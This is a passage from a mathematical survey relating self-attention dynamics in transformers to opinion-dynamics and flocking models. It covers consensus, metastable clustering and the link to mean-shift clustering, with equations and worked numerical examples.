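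Geshkovski and colleagues consider Krause's model to be perhaps the closest relative of attention. Gianfelice and Scola (2026), in *The consensus problem for opinion dynamics with local average random interactions*, go further and write that the equations for data in a transformer "are precisely those" of a consensus model such as Krause's. That is too strong for a trained transformer, because the equality above holds only for tokens of length 1 and identity matrices.

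Gianfelice and Scola study their own model, in which people make contact at random, with a probability that falls as their opinions move apart. They prove that everyone's opinions converge to the same value at a geometric rate if the network of contacts is sufficiently connected after the first round.

### A cut-off or a tail

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, two groups more than $c$ apart have no influence on each other. A Gaussian weight becomes very small with distance but never reaches zero, so any two groups always attract each other.

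The five opinions show how much this matters. Replace the cut-off with the weights $e^{-50\,(x_i-x_j)^2}$, which corresponds to β = 100. The weight is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.2 and 0.01 at 0.3, before each person's weights are divided by their sum. The opinions then develop as follows:

| Round | Cut-off at 0.2 | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 |
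| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.54, 0.56 |
| 2 | unchanged | 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.55, 0.55 |
| 300 | unchanged | 0.11 and 0.54 |
| 700 | unchanged | all at 0.25 |

After two rounds the two models look almost the same. Under the Gaussian weights, however, the groups drift towards each other, imperceptibly at first, and merge after about 600 rounds. They meet below the original average of 0.28 because the group of two gives a larger share of its attention to the group of three than the group of three gives to it. If the Gaussian is half as wide, merging takes about $2\times 10^{15}$ rounds.

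Consensus is certain here for the same reason as with fixed weights. The opinions never spread beyond their original range of 0.6, so every weight stays above a fixed positive number. The range must therefore shrink by at least a constant factor per round, though the guaranteed reduction is only about 1.5 parts in 100 million. *Convergence, stability and robustness of multidimensional opinion dynamics in continuous time* (2015) reports that Motsch and Tadmor proved the general version, in which opinions reach consensus if everyone influences everyone else at the start, whether or not the weights are symmetric. For weights with a cut-off, Jabin and Motsch proved that the opinions converge to an equilibrium, which can consist of several groups.

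The sphere requires a different proof because tokens can start spread around all of it, but the consensus theorems for SA and USA give the same conclusion for almost every initial configuration.

The example suggests why permanent clusters are hard to tell from temporary ones in practice. In a short run, or in a network with a few dozen layers, a permanent cluster looks the same as one that will merge after a million steps. Lorenz's survey mentions simulations in which modellers replaced the sharp bound of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a gradual one, and the results remained quite similar. A later section covers how long the separate clusters last.

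Weights can also increase with distance. Motsch and Tadmor (2013), in *Heterophilious dynamics enhances consensus*, argue that when people interact only within a limited range, they end up in fewer groups if they give the most weight to the least similar people within that range. Such people hold the ends of a chain together, much as the newcomer holds two groups together. Attention with β > 0 instead gives more weight to similar tokens, and raising β strengthens this preference. *A Unified View on Neural Message Passing with Opinion Dynamics* (2023) connects the tendency towards consensus with oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the nodes in a graph neural network too alike.

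### Tokens that can change length

On the sphere, all tokens have the same length. Without normalisation they do not, and Geshkovski and colleagues showed in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* that the outcome can then be several clusters even with $V = I$. They studied

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,V x_j$$

with learned matrices that are the same at every depth. Because the tokens usually grow exponentially, they followed the rescaled tokens $z_i = e^{-tV}x_i$. These obey

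$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,V\,(z_j - z_i),$$

which has the form of Krause's equation with an additional matrix $V$. The attention weights still depend on the original tokens $x_i = e^{tV}z_i$.

For $V = I$, the scores in terms of the rescaled tokens are $e^{2t}\,Qz_i\cdot Kz_j$, so the inverse temperature grows exponentially with time. The weights on all but the best match soon become so small that their total effect over the remaining time is finite, and tokens can stop moving before they merge.

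For example, suppose two tokens start at 1 and −1 on a line, with all three matrices equal to 1. Each token's attention weight on the other is initially 12% and falls faster than exponentially. The rescaled tokens move slightly closer and stop at about 0.95 and −0.95. If the weights had stayed at 12%, the rescaled tokens would have met at 0.

Length also matters. For tokens of any length, with $Q = K = I$,

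$$e^{x_i\cdot x_j} = e^{\|x_i\|^2/2}\; e^{\|x_j\|^2/2}\; e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2}.$$

The first factor cancels in the softmax, the middle one favours tokens with large norm, and the last is a Gaussian weight like those on the sphere. A few tokens with large norm can thus attract the others, and Geshkovski and colleagues call them leaders.

Where the tokens go depends mainly on $V$:

| Value matrix | Condition on $Q$ and $K$ | Where the tokens converge |
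|---|---|---|
| $V = I$ | $Q^\top K$ is positive definite | the boundary of a convex polytope, or the origin |
| One eigenvalue is real, positive and larger in size than all the others | $Q\varphi\cdot K\varphi > 0$ for its eigenvector $\varphi$ | at most three parallel hyperplanes |
| $V = -I$ | $Q^\top K = I$ | the origin |

The first two rows concern the rescaled tokens and the last concerns the original ones.

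In simulations with $V = I$, the tokens converge to the corners of a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces, such as a cube) from almost all starting positions. There are usually far fewer corners than tokens. The starting tokens and $Q^\top K$ determine the polytope, but Geshkovski and colleagues see no way to predict it without running the dynamics.

Tokens that cluster at these corners get close only relative to their size. If $V = I$ and two tokens give all their attention to the same leader, they have the same velocity, so the difference between them stays constant while their lengths grow. After dividing by $e^t$, the difference tends to zero. This is weaker than consensus on the sphere, though a network that normalises the tokens before using them would get nearly identical vectors.

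The hyperplane result covers more realistic matrices but describes only one direction. The component of a token along $\varphi$ grows fastest and eventually dominates the scores. The tokens with the largest positive and negative components become leaders, and the rescaled components of the others approach one of two values or, occasionally, zero. The tokens can still differ in the remaining $d-1$ directions. Simulations suggest, and Geshkovski and colleagues conjecture, that each eigenvalue of $V$ with a positive real part fixes one more direction.

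Some value matrices of a trained ALBERT model satisfy the condition on $V$. So do about 14% of random matrices with independent Gaussian entries for $d = 128$, and this share falls slowly towards zero as $d$ grows. The theorems assume one attention head and no feed-forward network. They do not give a rate of clustering, but in simulations most tokens cluster within a few layers.

*A Polarization Opinion Model Inspired by Bounded Confidence Communications* (Cyranka and Mucha, 2023) finds similar behaviour in an opinion model that makes no reference to transformers. Each person moves towards a single other person, chosen to increase the total disagreement, and the opinions end up at the corners of a convex shape that depends on where they started. For squared distances, the rule selects the person $j$ with the largest $(z_i - m)\cdot z_j$, where $m$ is the average opinion. Attention with $Q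 = K = V = I$ and a very large β selects the largest $z_i\cdot z_j$, so the only difference between the two rules is that the opinion model subtracts the average.

Geshkovski and colleagues argue that the tools for the older models, which they call "more primitive", cannot handle these dynamics. The rescaled equation shows why two of them fail. The proof of consensus needs weights that stay above a fixed positive number, but here they can approach zero over time. The results for a cut-off need weights that are exactly zero beyond some distance, but softmax weights are always positive. The matrix $V$ is also a difficulty because it can stretch, rotate or reverse the pull between tokens.

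## Flocking models and the attention head

In an opinion model, a person's opinion determines both whom they listen to and what others average. Flocking models separate these roles, since a bird's position determines which birds influence it, while its velocity is what others average. An attention head can separate them too, because $Q$ and $K$ determine the weights and $V$ determines what is averaged. With Gaussian weights, the averaging step of one flocking model is exactly an attention head. The theorems about flocks do not carry over to the SA dynamics, where the same vector determines the weights and is averaged.

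### Copying the neighbours' heading

In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move across a plane at the same constant speed. At each time step, a particle adopts the average direction of all particles within a distance $R$, itself included. If the unit vector $u_i$ is the heading of particle $i$ and $x_i$ its position, the rule is

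$$u_i \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i} u_j\Big), \qquad N_i = \{\,j : |x_j - x_i| \le R\,\}.$$

The particle then turns by a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$ and takes a step in its new direction.

Without the random turn, the rule has the form of an attention layer on the circle with $V = I$, normalisation and no residual connection. The weights are equal within the radius and zero beyond it, as in the Hegselmann–Krause model, but they depend on the particles' positions and not on the headings that the particles average.

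Vicsek and colleagues measured alignment by the length of the average heading, which is Kuramoto's order parameter. It is near 0 at high noise and near 1 at low noise and high density. At a density of 0.4 particles per square of side $R$, they estimated the critical noise as $\eta \approx 2.9$ radians, on a scale where $2\pi$ makes every heading completely random. They concluded that as noise falls below this value, alignment grows continuously, roughly as the square root of the distance from it, as in the Kuramoto model just above $K_c$. Later work, recounted in *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), showed that the transition is instead first order, meaning that alignment jumps.

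### Influence that fades with distance

The sharp radius makes Vicsek's model hard to analyse, because birds can lose contact with each other. Proofs of alignment therefore had to assume something about who stays connected to whom over the whole flight. Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, replaced the radius with an influence $\phi(r)$ that decreases with the distance $r$ but never reaches zero. They could then give conditions on the starting positions and velocities alone. In the form that later authors use, with the unit of time chosen to make the coupling strength 1, the model is

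$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = v_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n \frac{\phi(r_{ij})}{n}\,(v_j - v_i), \qquad r_{ij} = |x_i-x_j|.$$

The agents form a flock if their velocities converge to a common value while the distances between them stay bounded. The velocities must converge quickly enough, because agents with different velocities move apart, which weakens the influence that could align them.

Two numbers are enough to follow the race. Let $X$ be the largest distance between two agents and $V_{\max}$ the largest difference between two velocities. Every pair influences each other with a strength of at least $\phi(X)$, so

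$$\frac{dX}{dt} \le V_{\max}, \qquad \frac{dV_{\max}}{dt} \le -\phi(X)\,V_{\max}.$$

It follows that the quantity $V_{\max} + \int_0^X \phi(r)\,dr$ never increases. The flock can spread only until the integral of $\phi$ from $X(0)$ to $X(t)$ has used up the initial disagreement. Alignment is therefore certain if

$$V_{\max}(0) < \int_{X(0)}^\infty \phi(r)\,dr.$$

The distances then stay below a fixed limit, $\phi$ stays above a positive number, and the disagreement decays exponentially. Cotil (2022), in *Flocking of the Cucker-Smale and Motsch-Tadmor models on general weighted digraphs*, calls this the sharpest known condition for the original model.

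If the integral of $\phi$ is infinite, the agents align whatever their initial positions and velocities. For $\phi(r) = (1+r^2)^{-p}$, the integral is infinite when $p \le 1/2$. Cucker and Smale had already proved this alignment for $p < 1/2$, and had given a condition on the initial positions and velocities that guarantees it for $p \ge 1/2$.

Gaussian influence, the kind that corresponds to softmax, decays too quickly for this guarantee to hold. Take two birds on a line that start at the same point and fly apart at relative speed $s$, with $\phi(r) = e^{-r^2}$. Their relative speed falls by the integral of $\phi$ from 0 to their current distance, which is always less than 0.89. If $s = 0.5$, the birds end up flying at the same velocity, 0.55 apart. If $s = 1$, they keep separating for ever, at a speed that approaches about 0.11. In the opinion model, by contrast, two people's opinions always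 converge under Gaussian weights, however far apart they start.

### Dividing by the total influence

The factor $1/n$ was not in Cucker and Smale's original equation. Later authors added it to study the limit of very many agents, and Motsch and Tadmor (2011), in *A new model for self-organized dynamics and its flocking behavior*, pointed out a flaw in it. Suppose 10 birds fly close together while 990 others are so far away that they have practically no influence on them. The model still divides the influences on each of the 10 birds by 1,000, so the 10 align with each other 100 times more slowly than they would without the others.

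Motsch and Tadmor divided by the total influence on each agent instead:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,(v_j - v_i), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\phi(|x_i-x_j|)}{\sum_k \phi(|x_i-x_k|)}.$$

Each of the 10 birds now divides by about 10, so the distant group no longer slows them down. In the USA dynamics, tokens with negligible attention weights still slow the others down in the same way, but this does not happen in the SA dynamics.

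Normalising makes the weights asymmetric, as in the Hegselmann–Krause model, so the average velocity can change. In the Cucker–Smale model, by contrast, the flock always ends up with its initial average velocity. Motsch and Tadmor showed only that the final velocity in their model lies within the range of the initial ones, and they left open whether one can compute it from the starting state.

They proved alignment from any start if the integral of $\phi^2$ is infinite, a stricter condition than for the Cucker–Smale model. The stricter condition is not essential. In their later paper on heterophilious dynamics, Motsch and Tadmor showed that disagreement shrinks at least at the rate

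$$\min_{i,j}\sum_k \min(A_{ik}, A_{jk}),$$

which measures how much any two agents listen to the same others. If $\phi \le 1$, each weight is at least $\phi(X)/n$, so this rate is at least $\phi(X)$, and the argument for the Cucker–Smale model applies again.

For the two birds above, normalisation raises the greatest relative speed at which they still align from 0.89 to 1.07, which is still finite.

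### The softmax inside a flocking step

Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, showed what happens when the influence is Gaussian, $\phi(r) = e^{-\theta r^2}$ with a number $\theta > 0$. The squared distance expands to

$$|x_i - x_j|^2 = |x_i|^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j + |x_j|^2.$$

The factor $e^{-\theta|x_i|^2}$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels when agent $i$ divides by its total influence. What remains is a softmax:

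$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = 2\theta\, x_i\cdot x_j - \theta\,|x_j|^2.$$

The average velocity $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ is therefore the output of one attention head. The queries are $2\theta x_i$, the keys are $x_j$, each key has a bias of $-\theta|x_j|^2$, and the values are the velocities.

Three agents on a line show the equality in numbers. Let $\theta = 0.5$, so that the score is $x_i x_j - x_j^2/2$:

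| Agent | Position | Velocity | Scores for agents 1, 2, 3 | Attention weights | Average velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0, −4 | 0.62, 0.37, 0.01 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5, 2, 0 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.08 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 3.5, 6, 8 | 0.01, 0.12, 0.87 | −0.73 |

The distances give the same weights. Agent 1 is at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the three agents, so the influences are 1, 0.607 and 0.011. Dividing by their sum, 1.618, gives 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01.

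Without the bias, agent 1 would have scores of 1, 2 and 4 and would give 84% of its attention to agent 3, the farthest away. Ordinary dot-product attention lacks this bias, but a head can reproduce it if each token stores $|x_j|^2$ and a constant as extra entries. If all positions have the same length, as on the sphere, the bias is the same for every key and cancels, so the weights are those of the SA dynamics with $\beta = 2\theta$.

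### From the average to the full step

Salishev and colleagues summarise their result as one flocking step being one attention head, but the head supplies only the average. An Euler step of size $h$ also subtracts part of the agent's own velocity:

$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-h)\,v_i + h\sum_j A_{ij}v_j.$$

With $h = 1$, the new velocity is just the head's output, as in attention without a residual connection. A residual connection adds the head's output to the old velocity, which is the same as taking a flocking step with $h = 1/2$ and doubling the result. In the example, it gives 3.60, 2.19 and −1.73, while the half step gives 1.80, 1.10 and −0.87. If a layer then rescaled each velocity to length 1, the doubling would have no effect, but differences in speed would also disappear, as in Vicsek's model.

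The agents must also move, $x_i \leftarrow x_i + h v_i$. This step acts on each agent separately, so in a transformer the feed-forward network would perform it and would also have to update the stored value of $|x_i|^2$.

Without normalised weights, the discrete step can overshoot. Cucker and Smale give an example in which two birds influence each other so strongly that they swap velocities at every step and never converge. If the weights sum to 1 and $h \le 1$, every new velocity is a weighted average of old ones, so disagreement cannot grow. In the Gaussian case with two birds, each bird also gives itself at least half the weight, which rules out swapping.

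In the flocking head, the score falls steadily with distance, so the nearest agents have the largest scores. If agent $i$ keeps only its $k$ largest scores, an approximation called top-$k$ attention, it follows its $k$ nearest neighbours. Motsch and Tadmor cite three-dimensional observations by the StarFlag project, which found that real birds respond to a fixed number of neighbours rather than to everyone within a fixed radius.

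### What does not carry over to the SA dynamics

The equality applies to a single averaging step. Over many steps, flocks and the SA dynamics behave differently, because the weights in a flock are computed from different vectors than the ones being averaged.

Under SA, averaging moves two similar tokens closer together, which raises their attention weights on each other and makes them merge faster. In a flock, averaging makes velocities equal but leaves positions different, so a successful flock flies in a fixed formation. The equivalent in a transformer would be a set of tokens that agree in some of their entries and differ in the rest, which is not consensus as defined for SA.

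The proofs also differ. The consensus theorems for the sphere use an energy that rises until the tokens stop moving, but a flock keeps moving unless its common velocity is zero. The flocking proof instead compares the growth of $X$ with the decay of $V_{\max}$. This comparison has no counterpart on the sphere, where the distance between tokens is bounded.

In one respect, the flocking model is closer to a trained head than SA is, because it computes weights from one feature and averages another. A trained head can do the same with its learned matrices, but SA cannot because its matrices are the identity. Suppose a token stores a position and a velocity in separate entries, and each head computes its weights from the positions and updates only the velocities. If the positions stay fixed, the weights are the same in every layer, and the velocities follow the French–DeGroot model. In flocking,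 the velocities also move the positions. A transformer could represent this, but the equality gives no reason to think that training leads to it.

Causal masks also have a partial match in flocking models. Cotil studied hierarchies in which each agent responds only to agents ranked above it, much as a token attends only to earlier ones. If the followers give no weight to their own velocity, the Motsch–Tadmor model forms a flock from any initial state, however quickly influence fades with distance. This is easiest to see with one leader and one follower, where the follower gives the leader its full weight at any distance because it responds to no other agent.

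A token under a causal mask also attends to itself, which changes the result. With $\phi(r) = e^{-r^2}$, a follower that starts beside its leader and includes itself in the average catches up only if their relative speed is below about 0.54. Cotil's theorem for this case therefore includes a condition on the initial state.

### Transformers trained to predict flocks

Conversely, researchers have used transformers to predict how flocks move. Biswal, Elamvazhuthi and Sonthalia (2025), in *Universal Approximation of Mean-Field Models via Transformers*, simulated the Cucker–Smale model with 20 agents in a plane, $\phi(r) = 1/(1+r^2)$ and 500 random starts. The transformer received one token per agent, containing the agent's position and velocity at a given moment, and had to predict how fast both were changing.

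Its mean squared error was $1.9\times10^{-6}$, the lowest of the models they compared. The error was $3.3\times10^{-6}$ for a graph network that applies attention among each agent's 20 nearest neighbours and $6.7\times10^{-6}$ for an ordinary feed-forward network. Half of the target was easy to predict, since the rate of change of a position is the velocity, which the network received as input.

On recordings of a real school of 300 fish, of which about 220 were visible at a time, the transformer's error was much larger, at 0.022, but the next best model's was 0.065.

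Biswal and colleagues then used the trained transformer in place of the equation to simulate 30 agents, more than it was trained on. The simulated paths stayed close to the true ones, with errors generally below $10^{-4}$, although the position error grew steadily over time.

These results show that a transformer can learn the rule by which a flock moves, but they are not evidence that its own tokens flock. The flocking occurs in the data, and the experiment compares the network's output with the correct answer without tracking how the tokens move from layer to layer. The feed-forward network, which has no attention, came within a factor of four of the transformer's error.

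The same kind of transformer also learned to imitate gradient descent on the weights of a small neural network, a task unrelated to flocking. Biswal and colleagues proved that transformers can approximate any interaction rule of this general kind, provided that the rule changes smoothly enough with the state of the population. Their theorem leads us to expect success on the Cucker–Smale model, so that success doesn't show whether the tokens inside the network gather into clusters.

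## Several clusters that last a long time

Tokens under the SA dynamics form clusters long before they reach consensus. The consensus theorems for circles and spheres allow this, because they fix the number of tokens and put no limit on the time. A real network has a few dozen layers, so we need to know which arrangements the tokens pass through on the way to consensus and how long each one lasts. An arrangement that lasts very long but not for ever is a metastable state. In opinion models with a cut-off, by contrast, separate groups can be permanent.

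### Two time scales

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that metastable states exist under both SA and USA. They start the tokens in several small caps on the sphere. The cap around a point $w$ contains the tokens with $x\cdot w \ge 1-\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest cosine between points in different caps, measured after every cap has been enlarged from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. The caps must be small and far enough apart for the given β:

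$$1-\alpha-8\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon} > 0.$$

Under this condition there are two times, $T_1 < T_2$. No token leaves its enlarged cap before $T_2$. Between $T_1$ and $T_2$, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most $2e^{-\lambda\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number somewhat smaller than $1-\alpha$. The two times satisfy

$$T_1 \le 2n\,e^{8\varepsilon\beta} + e\,n\lambda\,\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1}, \qquad T_2 \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

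If the caps are so small that $\varepsilon\beta$ stays bounded, $T_1$ grows at most in proportion to β, while $T_2$ grows exponentially. For USA, these formulas apply to the equation with an extra factor $e^{-\beta}$, which only changes the unit of time.

For 100 tokens with β = 20, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, in caps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (a radius of about 8 degrees), the theorem guarantees that the clusters are tight by time 3,300 and still separate at time 48,500.

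The first number is far too pessimistic. Suppose the tokens of one group follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$ on a nearly flat patch of the sphere. The attention average then pulls each token towards the group's centre at $1/(1+\beta s^2)$ times its distance from it. The time needed to shrink the group from $s_0$ to $s$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(s_0^2-s^2)+\log\frac{s_0}{s}.$$

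At β = 20, a group with $s_0 = 0.1$ shrinks a hundredfold in about 4.7 units of time. The formula also gives a contraction time of order β, because a wide group needs a time proportional to β to contract, and shrinking any group to a size of $e^{-\lambda\beta/2}$ takes about $\lambda\beta/2$ units of time.

A simulation by Geshkovski and colleagues shows both time scales. Five tokens started at random positions on a circle with β = 4. They merged into two clusters by about time 9, and these stayed in place until about time 356.

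### Why the clusters barely move

The proof follows the token furthest from the centre of its cap. As in the argument for tokens in one hemisphere, the others in the cap can only pull it inwards. It gives each token outside the cap an attention weight of at most $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$, because the denominator includes its large score for itself. The outside tokens together can therefore lower the similarity $x\cdot w$ at a rate of at most $n\,e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$. The similarity must fall by $\varepsilon$ before the token can leave the enlarged cap, which gives the bound on $T_2$.

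A second estimate shows that the clusters become tight. If $\rho$ is the smallest cosine between two tokens in the same cap, then

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{n}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,e^{-\beta(1-\rho)} \;-\; 2n\,e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

The first term is the contraction within the cap, and the second is the worst possible disturbance from outside it. The first term is larger until $1-\rho$ falls to the order of $n^2e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$. The proof works in any dimension $d \ge 2$, but it assumes that all three matrices are the identity.

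The interaction energy also explains why the clusters last. The pull between two tokens at distance $r$ is at most about $r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2}$, which is tiny when they nearly coincide or are far apart. In an arrangement of tight, well-separated clusters, every pair of tokens is either very close or far apart, so the energy's gradient is exponentially small in β.

Felix Otto and Maria Reznikoff had developed a general theory of slow motion in such landscapes. It requires a region where the gradient has size at most $\delta$, surrounded by an energy steep enough to drive the system back. The system then approaches the region exponentially fast and stays near it for a time of order $1/\delta$. Geshkovski and colleagues verified these conditions only on the circle, and only for caps narrower than a fraction of $1/\sqrt\beta$, which is within the spring-like range used in the proofs for the circle.

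### The closest pair merges first

Once the clusters are tight, we can treat each one as a single token. If two clusters of equal size have cosine $c$, each pulls on the other with a weight of about $e^{-\beta(1-c)}$. The time scale of their merger is therefore $e^{\beta(1-c)}$. At β = 20, a modest difference in cosine changes it by a factor of 400:

| Cosine | Angle | Time scale $e^{\beta(1-c)}$ | Time until the cosine is 0.999 |
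|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 55 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 22,000 | 800 |

The last column gives merger times, found by integrating the SA equation for two equal clusters on their own. These times are shorter than the time scales because the clusters attract each other more strongly as they approach. When the time scale is long, the merger takes roughly $e^{\beta(1-c)}/(2\beta(1-c^2))$.

A merger can make the remaining clusters last longer. For example, three equal clusters might start on a circle at 0°, 37° and 97°. The first two meet near 18° after about 7 units of time, while the third hardly moves. This widens the gap to the third cluster from 60° to 78° (a cosine of 0.2), which raises the time scale for the next merger from 22,000 to about 9 million.

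Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, state the rule as a limit theorem for any dimension. They credit Geshkovski and colleagues with the result on the circle. As β tends to infinity, the two closest clusters move toward each other along the arc between them, and all the others stand still. The theorem assumes clusters of equal weight, a unique closest pair and matrices that act as multiples of the identity. It covers the motion only until just before the first merger.

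The theorem rescales time at the rate $e^{-\beta(1-c)}$, where $c$ has to be the current cosine between the two clusters. Rigollet states the theorem with the starting cosine $c(0)$. The limit then fails, because the attraction grows by a factor of $e^{\beta(c-c(0))}$ as the clusters approach, so the merger would take a vanishing share of the rescaled time.

### The energy climbs in steps

When the clusters are well separated, only pairs of tokens within the same cluster contribute noticeably to the interaction energy. As a fraction of its maximum, the energy is then the sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the tokens. Merging clusters with shares $p$ and $q$ raises this fraction by $2pq$. For three equal clusters, the fraction is 1/3. It rises to $(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2 = 5/9$ after the first merger and to 1 at consensus.

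The energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long plateaus. The jumps are steep because the gradient grows at least exponentially while two clusters approach each other. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, a resting point from which the energy still increases in some directions.

For a modified model on the circle, Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the energy converges to such a staircase as β tends to infinity. They merge tokens that come within about $1/\beta$ of each other into one heavier token, choose the starting positions carefully, and rescale time so that consensus arrives in finite time. The theorem does not cover the unmodified SA dynamics.

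### Clusters from a uniform start

The results so far assume that the tokens start in separate groups. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, analysed USA for a large number of tokens that start at random positions all around a circle, with no groups at first.

A perfectly uniform density never changes, but random tokens are slightly uneven. We can write the unevenness as a sum of waves and follow one of them, a density proportional to $1 + a\cos k\theta$ with a small amplitude $a$. To first order in $a$, the waves do not affect each other, and each one grows exponentially:

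$$\frac{da}{dt} = \gamma_k\,a, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{k^2}{\beta}\,I_k(\beta).$$

Here $I_k(\beta)$, a modified Bessel function, is the average of $e^{\beta\cos x}\cos kx$ over the circle. For large β it is proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\beta}$. The growth rate is then proportional to $k^2e^{-k^2/2\beta}$, which is largest at

$$k = \sqrt{2\beta}.$$

Two effects balance at this value. Long waves grow slowly because their density changes gently and the tokens have far to travel. Waves much shorter than $1/\sqrt\beta$, the distance over which attention acts, average out within each token's range. The same type of analysis predicted that clusters in the Hegselmann–Krause model are spaced 2.29 confidence bounds apart.

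At β = 5, the growth rates for $k = 2$, 3 and 4 are 14.0, 18.6 and 16.3, so the formula predicts three clusters. At β = 7, the rates for $k = 3$, 4 and 5 are 110, 117 and 96, so it predicts four. Simulations with 10,000 tokens produced the same numbers of clusters.

Bruno and colleagues proved that, as the number of tokens grows, the fastest wave comes to dominate after a time of order $\log n$, and the density becomes nearly periodic with the predicted number of bumps. They assume that each bump then collapses to a single point, and support this with simulations. In higher dimensions, their method still identifies the dominant pattern but does not give the number of clusters.

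The limit of many tokens also takes a very large number of tokens to reach. With 10,000 tokens, the random unevenness is of the order of 0.01, so the fastest wave has to grow about a hundredfold. At β = 7, the wave with $k = 3$ grows about 75-fold in the same time, so chance still has some influence on which wave dominates.

Under SA, all the growth rates are divided by $I_0(\beta)$, so the same wave grows fastest. For large β its rate is $2/e \approx 0.74$, so it takes about six units of time to grow a hundredfold. If one layer counts as one unit of time, clusters can form early in a network.

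These first clusters are $2\pi/\sqrt{2\beta}$ apart, so for any large β the exponent $\beta(1-c)$ for two neighbours is close to $\pi^2$, and they merge on a time scale of about $e^{\pi^2} \approx 19{,}000$. The theorem's exponentially long lifetime applies to clusters whose distance stays fixed as β grows, but here the distance shrinks. If neighbours merge in pairs, the spacing doubles and the exponent quadruples, which gives a time scale of about $10^{17}$. Even the first time scale is far longer than the depth of a real network.

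### Attention as mean-shift clustering

The SA dynamics are also an existing clustering method from statistics. Statisticians can estimate a density from data points by placing a narrow Gaussian bump on each point and adding the bumps up. The mean-shift algorithm then moves every point uphill until it reaches a peak, or mode, of this estimate, and points that reach the same peak form a cluster. In Cheng's 1995 version, blurring mean-shift, the bumps move with the points, so the estimate changes too.

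Let the bumps have width $1/\sqrt\beta$ and keep the points on the unit sphere. As in the comparison with Krause's model, each bump is then $e^{\beta\,x\cdot x_j}$ times a constant, which disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm along the sphere:

$$\nabla\log\sum_j e^{-\beta\|x-x_j\|^2/2} = \nabla\log\sum_j e^{\beta\,x\cdot x_j} = \beta\,P_x\,\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x\cdot x_k}}.$$

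At $x = x_i$, the right-hand side is β times the velocity of token $i$ under SA. Rigollet therefore calls the two dynamics identical, which is correct if time is rescaled by the factor β. The equality is exact for every β and dimension if the matrices are the identity. The five opinions that merged under Gaussian weights in an earlier section were an example of blurring mean-shift on a line.

This connection suggests another way to predict the number of clusters. Early on, tokens move towards the nearest peak of the smoothed starting density, so the number of peaks should be close to the number of first clusters. Geshkovski, Rigollet and Sun (2024), in *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators*, counted the peaks for $n$ random points from a normal distribution on the real line. If β grows with $n$ faster than some small power of $n$ and more slowly than $n^2$ by a similar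 margin, the expected number of peaks is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}.$$

Almost all the peaks lie in two belts on either side of the centre, where

$$2\log n - 3\log\beta \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; 2\log n - \log\beta.$$

For 10,000 points and β = 100, the belts extend from about 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Nearer the centre, the points are so dense that their bumps blend into one peak. Further out, there are too few points to matter. The belts contain about $\sqrt\beta$ peaks per unit of length and have a length of order $\sqrt{\log\beta}$, so the number of peaks should grow like $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$. In simulations it grew like $\beta^{0.504}$, with no visible logarithmic factor.

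The factor $\sqrt{\log\beta}$ comes from the tails of the normal distribution, and a uniform distribution on a circle has no tails. The Kac–Rice formula, which the proof also uses, gives about $1.2\sqrt\beta$ starting peaks for many uniformly distributed points. At β = 81 that is 11 peaks, while the fastest-growing wave has $k = 13$. Simulations of SA at this β, with 200 and with 1,000 tokens on a circle, also produced on the order of $\sqrt\beta$ clusters. The theorem concerns points on a line that do not move. It is plausible to assume that the tokens form one cluster for each starting peak, but peaks can merge while the tokens move.

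Mean-shift also explains what happens when β is large and the tokens are dense. The bumps are then so narrow that the estimate is almost equal to the density $\mu$ itself. The velocity becomes $\nabla\log\mu/\beta$, and the continuity equation turns into

$$\partial_t\mu = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Delta\mu.$$

This is the heat equation run backwards. It sharpens a bump instead of spreading it out, reducing the bump's variance by $2/\beta$ per unit of time. In a simulation with β = 10 by Bruno and colleagues, 10,000 tokens gathered into three clusters where the reversed equation predicted them.

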